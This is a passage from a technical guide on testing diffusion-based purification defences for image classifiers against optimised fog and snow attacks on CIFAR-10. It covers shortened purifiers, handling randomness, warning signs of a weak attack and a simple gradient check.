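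A shorter purifier would make the test practical. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that deterministic denoising kept 42.2% accuracy with five steps and 41.2% with a hundred. Using five steps instead of 150 would cut the computing time to about four days per level, or 24 days for all six. The result would apply only to the five-step purifier, which is a different defence from the standard DiffPure and may handle fog differently. Lee and Kim's approach would test the standard version with less computation, by computing gradients through a shortened purifier and measuring accuracy with the full one.

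Stopping the attack as soon as a picture fails saves a lot of time, but with a random defence, a picture may fail once by chance and then pass the next nine runs. The tester should count it as broken only if it fails again with fresh noise.

### Signs of a failed attack

High accuracy under attack can mean that the purifier works or that the attack doesn't. These results should make a tester suspect the attack:

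- Accuracy barely falls as the budget grows. The high fog budget includes every fog that the low one allows, so a competent attack should do at least as much damage with it.
- Optimised weather does no more harm than random weather of the same strength.
- Weather optimised against the classifier alone works better than weather optimised against the whole defence. The attacker with more information should not do worse, so the gradient through the purifier is probably wrong or too noisy.
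- BPDA beats the full gradient.
- Accuracy keeps falling when the tester doubles the PGD steps or EOT samples, which is a particular risk with the revised snow attack.
- The attack returns clean pictures when it fails, as AutoAttack did with SODEF.
- Accuracy stays high even when the attacker knows the random numbers. Knowing them removes the main excuse for a weak gradient, and it lowered DiffPure to 23.7% on CIFAR-10.

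A tester can check the gradient directly, with little computation, by fixing the random numbers, changing one broad fog setting by a tiny amount, and measuring how much the loss changes. If the gradient for that setting is 2.0, raising the setting by 0.001 should raise the loss by about 0.002. If the loss doesn't change, or moves the other way, the gradient code has an error, and the purifier's score will be misleadingly high however many passes the attack makes through it.
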